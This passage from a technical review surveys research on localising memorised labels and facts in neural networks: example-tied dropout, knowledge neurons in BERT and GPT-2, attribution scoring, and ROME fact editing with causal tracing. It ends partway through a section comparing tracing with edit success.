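They also asked whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. Their selectivity index was

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{other}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage ablating the unit did: the correlation was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10.

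*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how to test this by penalising selectivity during training. Networks trained this way did not need selective units, and some performed better without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity seems to matter in the first few passes through the training data.

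The same caution applies to units that respond to single images. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) found many units highly sensitive to individual training images throughout networks trained without labels. This finding measures how the units respond, and the network may not need them.

### Controls that could tell them apart

One useful control would be to copy the activations of the five chosen channels from the finished network into a version saved before it learned the wrong labels. If the earlier version then output "dog", those channels would be sufficient for the label. A failure would be less informative, since its later layers might not be able to use the activations. A simpler control would be to remove five channels that the search had chosen for a different mislabelled image. If this disrupted the "dog" label just as easily, the original five would not be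 specific to that label.

Nobody seems to have run the transplant on these image classifiers, but *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse experiment in small language models. They trained a model on four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers, then replaced activations in the finished model with activations from before memorisation. This disrupts the model less than zeroing, because the replacement values come from a model that could already add. Doing this in the later MLP layers sharply weakened recall of the wrong answers, while accuracy on new additions was 100%.

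One of the memorised errors was 3536 + 4028 = 6108. The most important neuron for this error normally responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000, and the second range includes the correct answer, 7,564. After memorisation, its activation on this problem had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, but its response to other problems was largely unchanged. So a neuron can be important for one memorised error while being used mainly for thousands of other sums, and switching it off would affect all of them.

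Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, worked with directions in the weights instead of channels. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 10% of the labels wrong. They then split the weight matrices of two MLP blocks into components and estimated how sharply the model's error, averaged over many images, curves when each component changes. Components that many images rely on score high, while those that serve single images mostly fade into the background. Removing the low-scoring components had these effects:

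| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images given their wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled images given their true class | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The return of the true classes suggests that the model had kept most of what it needed to recognise these images. Merullo and colleagues think memorisation is probably highly distributed. A cruder method, which drops the smallest components of the same matrices without measuring curvature, also cut the wrong labels to 3.5%, though it recovered fewer true classes. Many kinds of damage may therefore remove wrong labels, so their disappearance alone does not show that an edit has found where they were stored.

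The network may not store the labels independently of one another. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with entirely random labels. The more images the dataset contained, the fewer times a network had to process each one to learn its label. If each label were stored separately, this number should not depend on how many other images there are. With a fixed batch size, their fitted curve implies about 59 presentations per image for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. At that batch size, larger datasets also get more weight updates per pass, but the number still fell when Attri and Guth kept the updates per pass roughly constant. They have not identified the cause.

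On balance, the later results favour distributed storage, which would make the five channels weak points. But none of the later experiments tested those channels directly, and a few labels may still have their own channels.

### Example-tied dropout

A network can also be built to keep its memorised labels in a known place. Maini and colleagues did this with example-tied dropout, a variant of a standard technique, dropout, that switches off random neurons during training. It works as follows:

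1. In every layer, a fixed share of the neurons stays on for all images. These are the generalisation neurons.
2. Each training image gets its own random selection of the remaining neurons, the memorisation neurons. The selection never changes.
3. When an image comes up in training, the network uses all the generalisation neurons and only that image's memorisation neurons.
4. After training, all the memorisation neurons are switched off.

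What many images have in common can settle in the generalisation neurons, because every image trains them. A wrong label gets little support there and has an easier route through the neurons that are always on for its image. The results for ResNet-9 were:

| | Wrong labels reproduced | Accuracy on correctly labelled training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
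| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

The rate of remaining wrong labels is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. On MNIST, the network misclassifies 0.7% of new images. If those mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will choose any particular wrong label about 0.08% of the time. The same calculation gives 1.2% for SVHN and 1.9% for CIFAR-10, so only on CIFAR-10 could many of the wrong labels have survived in the generalisation neurons.

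Most of the correctly labelled images that the network then got wrong were ambiguous, one of a kind, or mislabelled in the original dataset. A network with ordinary dropout and a sparse network of comparable size both still memorised the wrong labels, reproducing more than 99% of them.

These neurons are dedicated to memorisation in general, not to single images. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, each image's selection was a fifth of the neurons, so a typical memorisation neuron served at least 10,000 of the 50,000 training images. Switching them all off removes nearly every wrong label, but this does not show that an engineer could delete one label and keep the others. The experiment also shows only that training can separate memorisation from other learning, not that ordinary training does. Later researchers have used a similar principle to train language models to keep chosen data in assigned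 weights.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, retested the method on ResNet-9 and a vision transformer. It worked for random wrong labels but failed when an attacker had added the same small visual trigger to many images and given them all the same wrong label. A trigger shared by many images is a regular pattern, so the generalisation neurons learn it. Another method, which weakens a small set of important parameters, removed triggers well but failed on random wrong labels. Schoepf and colleagues attribute that failure to the random labels being spread over more of the network.

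Their own method needs no special training beforehand, but it does need some of the bad examples. It adds new neurons to a trained network, suppresses the known bad examples in the original neurons, and continues training so that the bad associations form in the new neurons, which it then discards. After treatment, the ResNet-9 gave the true class for 81% of the corrupted images, up from 35%, averaged over random labels, swapped classes and triggers.

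### Finding the wrong labels

An auditor can use the fragility of wrong labels to find mislabelled images without knowing where the labels are stored. Maini and colleagues ranked images as more suspicious when fewer channels were needed to flip the classifier's answer. This ranking placed a random mislabelled image above a random correctly labelled one 89% of the time.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, use gradients instead. Once a network has learned a wrong label, the gradient for that image shrinks almost to nothing, but its pattern across the weights survives. If $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to label $y$, the gradient has the form

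$$g = -(1 - p_y)\, h$$

where $h$ is the gradient of the label's lead over the other classes. Learning the label drives $1 - p_y$ towards zero, and dividing $g$ by its total size cancels that factor. For a cat labelled "dog", the resulting pattern matches neither the typical dog nor the typical cat. Relabelled "cat", it matches the cats again, and the method flags the image.

On the noisiest set of human labelling errors for CIFAR-10, ranking by the pattern put wrong labels above right ones 94–96% of the time, even though the network had learned nearly all of the wrong labels. Ranking by the size of the network's error did so 73–76% of the time. The method misses many errors between similar classes. To use it, an auditor needs the training images and their labels, or statistics that the data's owner computes from them. The auditor can then check whether a suspected label is wrong, but cannot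 use the method to list the associations in a network whose training data is gone.

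## Knowledge neurons in BERT and GPT-2

Language models learn facts from ordinary text, which has no planted errors to look for. The best-known claim that these facts have their own neurons comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). Dai, Dong and colleagues searched the 36,864 MLP neurons of BERT-base for the few that matter most when the model states a given fact, and called them knowledge neurons. Their method measures a neuron's influence on the answer, and researchers still dispute whether this shows where the model stores the fact.

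### Scoring a neuron

BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, so Dai and colleagues tested it with a cloze task, which uses sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Each fact has a subject, a relation and a one-word answer, and it counts as known if BERT ranks the right word first.

Take one neuron $i$ and call its activation at the blank $\bar w_i$. Force the neuron to some other value $w$, let the rest of the model run as usual, and write $P_x(w)$ for the probability that BERT then gives to the right answer on prompt $x$. The neuron's attribution score is

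$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

The calculation starts the neuron at zero, raises it gradually to its normal activation, and adds up how strongly the probability of "Dublin" responds along the way. This is integrated gradients, a general method from 2017. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps:

$$\text{Attr}_i \approx \frac{\bar w_i}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P_x\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\, \bar w_i\right)}{\partial w_i}$$

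A single gradient at the normal activation can give an important neuron a low score. Suppose a neuron's normal activation is 4, and raising it from 0 to 4 increases the probability of "Dublin" from 12% to almost 100% along the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{2-2w})$. The curve is nearly flat at 4, so multiplying the gradient there by the activation gives a score of only 0.02. The integral gives 0.88, and the 20-step sum gives 0.86.

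For a single neuron, the integral equals $P_x(\bar w_i) - P_x(0)$, the drop in probability from ablating that neuron (setting it to zero). The scores that Dai and colleagues computed are probably only approximations of this drop. They needed an average of 13.3 seconds to find the neurons for a fact with nine prompts. A separate 20-step sum for every neuron would take 6.6 million gradients, so they presumably raised all the neurons in a layer together, which takes only 2,160 gradients. If so, the scores in a layer add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer, and each neuron's score is its share of that effect.

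Integrated gradients is popular partly because it comes with formal guarantees. For example, it always gives the same scores to two networks that compute the same function. *Truth Neurons* (2025) cites such properties when it uses the method to look for neurons that help a model tell true statements from false ones. The guarantees concern how to divide an effect among its causes, not where a network stores information.

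### From scores to a handful of neurons

A neuron can score highly because it responds to grammar or to a particular word in the prompt. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 phrasings per relation. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the maximum. They then kept only those that passed on most phrasings of the same fact, initially requiring 70%.

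They adjusted this requirement for each relation, five percentage points at a time, until its facts had an average of two to five neurons. The overall average was 4.13. Because the procedure was designed to produce a number in this range, the average is not evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

The choice of prompts also determines which kind of neuron the method keeps. Prompts that all mention Ireland but vary the relation would favour neurons for Ireland in general. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) uses prompts of this kind to look for neurons that respond to one named entity.

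### What the neurons did in BERT

For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure but scored each neuron by its activation. The percentages below are relative, so a 29% drop lowers an answer's probability from 60% to about 43%.

| | Knowledge neurons | Most active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Overlap between two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
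| Overlap between two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability after zeroing | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change after doubling | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The neurons selected by gradients clearly matter more than the most active ones. Doubling their activations adds little evidence that they store the fact, because amplifying any neuron with a large positive gradient on a prompt will tend to raise the answer's probability, whatever the neuron normally does. Zeroing them is more informative, but in BERT the answer keeps about 71% of its original probability on average, so most of its support must come from elsewhere.

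The overlaps suggest that some of these neurons are tied to a relation, or to a common answer, rather than to a single fact. Two facts with the same relation share more than a quarter of their neurons, but the overlap between different relations is low, which rules out neurons that help with every answer. This pattern looks like the composition Olah described, with one neuron for capitals and another for Ireland.

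Dai and colleagues also collected new sentences from the web and hid a word in each. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the hidden answer, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject. The sentences that most activated the two neurons found for Dublin described it as the capital and largest city of Ireland, while those that activated them least mentioned both places but not the word "capital". The neurons therefore respond to more than the two names, but a neuron that responded to the word "capital" would also pass this test.

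### Edits and erasures

If the neurons hold the facts, changing their output weights should change the answers. To replace an answer $t$ with $t'$, Dai and colleagues took the fact's neurons, dropped those that also served 10% or more of the facts with the same relation, and edited the rest:

$$v_i' = v_i - e_t + 8\, e_{t'}$$

Here $e_t$ is BERT's vector for the word $t$. The edit changed BERT's top answer in 48.5% of cases and made the intended new answer the top one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed the top answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the intended one.

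Random neurons are a weak control, though. Most of them are probably almost inactive on the prompt, and an inactive neuron adds almost nothing to the output, whatever its output weights are. An active neuron with no connection to the fact would also push BERT towards the new answer, since the edit adds eight copies of that answer's vector. A fairer comparison would use neurons that are equally active on the prompt but have low attribution scores.

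To erase a relation, they chose the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set those neurons' output weights to zero. They measured the damage in perplexity, which doubles when the typical probability of the right word halves.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Change | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | +106.6% | +1.1% |
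| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | +36.7% | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | +141.2% | +10.1% |

The erasures were fairly selective but far from complete. If the perplexity covers only the missing answers, the typical probability of the right citizenship fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. Deleting private data this way would have made it only a little harder to extract, and would have damaged a whole relation instead of one person's record. Dai and colleagues presented both experiments as proofs of concept.

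### Two neurons for "this" and "these"

The search can also find a few neurons for things other than facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to English grammar in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which BERT must choose between singular determiners ("this", "that") and plural ones ("these", "those"). They ran the search on 1,000 sentences for each determiner-noun pair.

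The search identified one neuron in BERT's upper layers for every pairing with "these" or "those", and another for 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% of pairings with "that". It never identified the plural neuron for singular pairings, or the singular neuron for plural ones. Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of other plural words that the search had not used, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but more often comes before a plural one. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

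These neurons had little effect on BERT's final choice. In the experiment with the largest effect, BERT preferred the grammatical word in 100% of cases before the intervention and 94.8% afterwards. Editing facts through knowledge neurons was also unreliable. In other researchers' tests on two larger models, these edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

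Niu and colleagues argue from this that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge, and they make a similar case against ROME, a method that edits facts by rewriting a weight matrix in one layer. Part of this argument is about the definition of "knowledge", which doesn't matter to an engineer who needs to remove a link between a name and an address. The failure to change answers is a more serious problem for the engineer, because it shows that finding a few influential neurons is not enough to control what the model outputs. The neurons may still store something, since BERT may add up many small contributions or have another route to the same answer.

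### When the question changes

Dai and colleagues' filter relies on the assumption that different phrasings of a fact use the same neurons. Because it discards any neuron that does not recur across phrasings, how often the assumption is wrong cannot be measured from the filtered results. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) left the filter out and compared the neurons for each phrasing directly. Their consistency score is the number of neurons that appear for at least two phrasings, divided by the number that appear for any. For example, if three phrasings give the sets {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {F, G, H}, only A recurs among the eight neurons, so the score is 0.125.

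Most scores were low. In GPT-2, facts above the researchers' cut-off averaged 0.21, and facts below it averaged 0.03. In one example, changing "has the position of" to "holds the position of" in a sentence about the German politician Christoph Ahlhaus activated a visibly different set of neurons. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with three attribution methods. The share of facts that all three methods classed as inconsistent was 42% in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B.

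For inconsistent facts, erasing the whole unfiltered set of neurons for one phrasing seldom removed the fact under the other phrasings. A defender of knowledge neurons could reply that the unstable neurons are the ones that respond to wording, which the filter is meant to remove. But the unfiltered sets also contain any neurons that the phrasings share, and if those held the fact, erasing them should have removed it under the other phrasings too. In this table, the first three result columns are scores from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

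| Model and facts | Neurons erased | Success on the original question | Success on paraphrases | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, consistent | One phrasing's | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 2% |
| GPT-2, inconsistent | One phrasing's | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 6% |
| GPT-2, inconsistent | All phrasings' | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 202% |
| LLaMA3-8B, inconsistent | One phrasing's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
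| LLaMA3-8B, inconsistent | All phrasings' | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

Erasing the neurons for every phrasing of a fact affected the model's answers to the paraphrases but badly damaged the model. Chen and colleagues propose that these neurons are tied to a particular question rather than to a fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores, the neurons for that question became less active, while other neurons hardly changed.

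Their last experiment supports the original idea more. They chose neurons whose scores were high on average across phrasings and varied little between them. Erasing these from GPT-2 scored 0.40 on paraphrases of inconsistent facts and raised perplexity by only 10%. So even these facts seem to depend partly on a group of neurons shared across phrasings, which a search based on one question tends to miss. An engineer would therefore need to test any deletion on many phrasings, because success on the original question does not reliably predict success on the others.

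### Several sets for one fact

A model may have more than one set of neurons that can support the answer to the same question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for such sets in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT. They zeroed each knowledge neuron separately and kept those whose removal barely lowered the answer's probability. They then zeroed these in pairs and recorded the pairs whose removal lowered the probability a lot. They stopped at pairs because testing larger groups would have taken too long.

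They called the members of such pairs degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job. In the toy table of four neurons and three facts, B and C were degenerate for Oslo. The researchers distinguished this from duplication because each neuron may also serve other facts, as B served Lima. Removing a neuron that is redundant for one fact can therefore still harm another.

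*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, allowed sets of any size and grouped neurons by the strength of the connections between them. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's sets lowered the answer's probability by 9.32% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. In the same test, suppressing all the pairs that the earlier method found lowered the probability by just 0.9%.

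The researchers conclude that each set can express the fact independently, but the results also fit a simpler account in which each set contributes half of the right answer's lead over its rivals. For facts with two sets, suppressing one lowered the probability of the right answer by 7.9%, and suppressing both lowered it by 53%. Suppose the right answer's score is 4 points higher than that of its only rival, and each set contributes 2 of those points. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives the right answer 98.2% with both sets, 88.1% with one and 50% with neither. These are drops of about 10% and 49%, close to the measured ones.

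Experiments on whole layers give stronger evidence that models have alternative routes to the same fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They passed the vectors for "Angela Merkel" through only a few chosen layers and, in the layers between, substituted vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, so that those layers could not supply anything about Merkel. They then looked for small sets of layers that still led the model to answer "German".

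Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one alternative set of layers that also worked. The alternatives contained more layers and lay deeper in the model than the set it normally uses. The experimenters tested each set by blocking all the other layers' processing of the name and checking whether the model still produced the answer. The experiments on degenerate neurons, by contrast, silenced only a fact's other sets of neurons and left the rest of the model running. Because a layer contains thousands of neurons, the layer results cannot show whether a few neurons account for most of each layer's contribution.

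### The last layer of GPT-2

An influential neuron might have nothing to do with the fact. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, examined the 3,072 MLP neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and picked out 27 whose roles he could describe. Seven are active on most text and respond to different signs that the next word is predictable. The other 20 act when it is less predictable, for example by favouring common words like "the" or suppressing wrong candidates. Balogh calls the 27 a routing group because he thinks they adjust a prediction made by earlier parts of the model.

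He then ran integrated gradients on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the routing group, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight routing neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. A neuron that stored one fact, such as the capital of France, should not also rank highly for an unrelated fact, such as the chemical symbol for gold.

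Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, barely changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons make the model favour common words, so zeroing them makes the factual answer more likely. The increase is puzzling because a positive attribution score should mean that zeroing a neuron lowers the answer's probability. Ranking neurons by the absolute value of their scores would explain it, and so would strong interactions among the 20.

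In another test, he added up the contributions of the layer's other neurons on 160 factual prompts, starting with the largest. The right answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts, most of them heavily constrained phrases such as "300,000 km per second", and for none of the 15 capital cities.

The evidence comes from one small model, one layer and few prompts. GPT-2's answer is often fixed before the last layer, and Balogh accepts that MLP blocks in the middle of the model may supply facts. He also points out that routing neurons are influential by definition, so the comparison with chance exaggerates the overlap. He writes that it is an open question whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts or do similar routing work.

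Two results suggest that the neurons Dai and colleagues identified differ from Balogh's group. Dai's neurons rarely overlapped between relations, and zeroing them lowered the right answer's probability. The neurons in BERT that resemble Balogh's group are the most active ones, which overlapped heavily between unrelated facts and had little effect on the answer. However, the two procedures also differ, because Balogh took a fixed 20 neurons for each prompt, whereas Dai and colleagues required neurons to recur across phrasings and kept about four.

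### Attribution in larger models

Defenders of the approach can accept many of these criticisms and blame the scoring method. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no gradients:

$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(t \mid h + v) - \log p(t \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream just before the neuron's contribution $v$ is added, and $p(t \mid h)$ is the probability the model would give the answer $t$ if it predicted directly from $h$. One run of the model is enough to score every neuron. They applied the same idea to units inside the attention blocks.

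Zeroing the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons for each prompt lowered the right answer's average probability from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. Zeroing 100 MLP neurons and 200 attention units lowered it by more than 99% in both models, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units lowered it by well under 1%. These 300 units are about 0.06% of the total in Llama-7B. The effect is much stronger than the one Dai and colleagues found, and it shows that recall of a fact can depend on a very small part of a large model.

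The neurons were less specific to individual facts. Yu and Ananiadou counted the neurons that ranked in the top 300 for more than half of the prompts with the same type of answer. GPT2-large had 71 for capital cities and 137 for months, while Llama-7B had 18 and 95. One of these, an MLP neuron in GPT2-large, has output weights that favour Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland and other countries. It can help the model name a country, but something else has to determine which one.

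These scores also identify only neurons that act directly on the answer. Yu and Ananiadou searched separately for neurons in earlier layers that activate them, which they call query neurons. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons lowered the right answer's probability by 95% on average in both models, though their output weights seldom had any recognisable connection to the answer. Removing either group makes the model lose the fact, so a high score in one group does not mean the fact is stored there.

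Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, dealt with neurons that serve every question by marking them down. They turned questions into multiple-choice form, so that Llama-2-7B could answer with a single letter even when the full answer was long. They then multiplied each neuron's integrated-gradients score by

$$\log \frac{|C|}{n_i + 1}$$

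where $|C|$ is the number of questions and $n_i$ is the number for which neuron $i$ scored highly. With 552 questions, a neuron that appears for only one has its score multiplied by 5.6, and a neuron that appears for half of them has it multiplied by 0.7. They also removed any neuron that appeared for more than 30% of questions. Many of these favoured punctuation, common words or the option letters themselves, much like the neurons that Balogh later described in GPT-2.

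About 13 to 15 neurons per question remained. To measure selectivity, the researchers divided the effect of changing a question's neurons on that question by the effect on questions from unrelated fields. When they zeroed neurons for questions on school subjects, this ratio was 5.6 for their method and 1.0 for a version of Dai and colleagues' method. A ratio of 1.0 means that changing the neurons affected their own question no more than unrelated ones. On facts in six languages, the ratios were 36.0 and 1.8.

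This is the best evidence that a careful search can find relatively selective neurons in a larger model. Still, suppressing or boosting these neurons flipped the model's answer at most 24.8% of the time. The neurons for any two school subjects overlapped by 35–49%. Because the comparison used questions from other fields, a neuron used for all of biology would count as selective for a single question about cells.

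### Influence and storage

An attribution score estimates how much less likely the answer would be if one neuron's activation were zero and the rest of the model ran as usual. It is therefore evidence about whether the neuron is necessary for the answer, not whether it is sufficient or selective for it.

A neuron can affect the probability of an answer without storing any information about it. Suppose that "Dublin" and "Cork" have equal scores on the Ireland prompt until one neuron lowers the score of "Cork" by 2. The probability of "Dublin" rises from 50% to 88%, so the neuron receives a high attribution score of 0.38. But its output weights may be perpendicular to the vector for "Dublin", and it may lower the scores of smaller cities in any sentence about a national capital. Zeroing this neuron would make "Dublin" less likely, but so would zeroing a neuron that stored the link from Ireland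 to Dublin, so the test can't distinguish between them.

Other measurements can help separate these cases. A researcher can check whether the neuron's output weights favour the answer, and whether its input weights respond to this subject and not to similar ones. The neuron that favours many countries passes the first check for "Ireland", but its output weights cannot explain why the model chooses Ireland over Chile. Copying a neuron's activation into a different prompt tests sufficiency more directly. Balogh tried this with the top 20 neurons for five pairs of countries and capitals, and none of the capitals transferred to the new prompt. But five pairs are very few, and GPT-2 may already have retrieved the facts by its last layer.

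A neuron that stores the fact can still get a low score if other neurons store it too, so a low score doesn't rule a neuron out. If an engineer deletes the highest-scoring neurons and the answer disappears, the engineer has tested only one way the network produces the answer, on one set of questions.

The experiments show that a few neurons in BERT or GPT-2 can strongly affect the recall of a fact, that this effect is sometimes fairly selective, and that which neurons matter often depends on the wording. None of them shows that an ordinary fact is stored in a few neurons that do nothing else. Balogh suggests that sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of learned directions, may separate information that individual neurons mix together.

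Attribution is also limited as an auditing tool because $P_x$ is the probability of the correct answer, so the auditor must supply that answer before any neuron can be scored. An auditor who already suspects that a model links a certain person to a certain address can look for the neurons involved, but can't use the formula to discover which addresses the model holds.

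## Rewriting facts in GPT-style models

Edits to a few knowledge neurons seldom make a model give the intended new answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had far more success with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the output weights of a whole MLP layer. They used it on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), which read text from left to right and predict the next token. They chose the layer using causal tracing, a method for finding the activations that carry a fact. Later experiments showed that edits also work in layers where tracing finds little, so a successful edit may not reveal where the model stored the original fact.

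### Causal tracing

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back the clean vector at one token and one layer.

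The indirect effect of that vector is the amount of probability it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

This is closer to a test of sufficiency than of necessity, because it measures whether one clean vector is enough to help recover the right answer in a run corrupted by noise. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, peaking at layer 15. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

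Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

### The rank-one edit

ROME treats the output weights of one MLP block as a matrix memory. The matrix $W$ has one column per neuron, containing that neuron's output weights. The key $k$ is now the list of all the neurons' activations at the last token of the subject, and the block outputs $Wk$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

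1. It runs the model on "The Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averages the activations. This gives the key $k_*$.
2. It uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same sort of thing.
3. It changes the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

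$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how strongly and in what combinations the neurons respond to Wikipedia text. Of all the changes that produce $v_*$ exactly, the one computed with $C$ disturbs the outputs for other keys the least. Suppose a block has two uncorrelated neurons, and the first has nine times the average squared activation of the second. If $k_* = (1, 1)$, the first neuron's output weights supply 10% of the required change and the second's supply 90%. A different subject that activates only the first neuron then receives 10% of the edit, instead of the half it would receive without $C$.

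More generally, an input with key $k$ receives this fraction of the edit:

$$s(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

A good edit needs $s$ close to 1 whenever the text is about the Space Needle and close to 0 otherwise.

The edit is local to one layer and shifts that layer's output along only one direction, $\Lambda$, but it changes the output weights of almost every neuron in the layer. In GPT-2 XL, this means 6,400 neurons and about 10 million weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use the regular pattern of these changes to identify the edited layer and the type of fact.

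Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false facts such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. For similar subjects, such as other physicists, the old answer should stay ahead. The percentages for 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL were:

| | Success on the original prompt | Success on paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
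|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" compared edits at different tokens and layers. Edits carried over best to paraphrases when made at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Causal tracing had pointed to the same region, and the paper took this match as confirmation that the region stores facts. But both results are averages over many facts, and the averages can peak in the same place even if the two methods give different locations for each fact.

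### Where tracing points and where edits work

If edits work by replacing the stored fact, they should work best in the layers that tracing identifies for that particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured the tracing effect around each one, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They scored an edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

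$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which leaves tracing little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried weaker editing methods and four other tasks:

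| Task | What the edit tries to do |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make a false answer likely |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make the true answer likely even when noise hides the subject |

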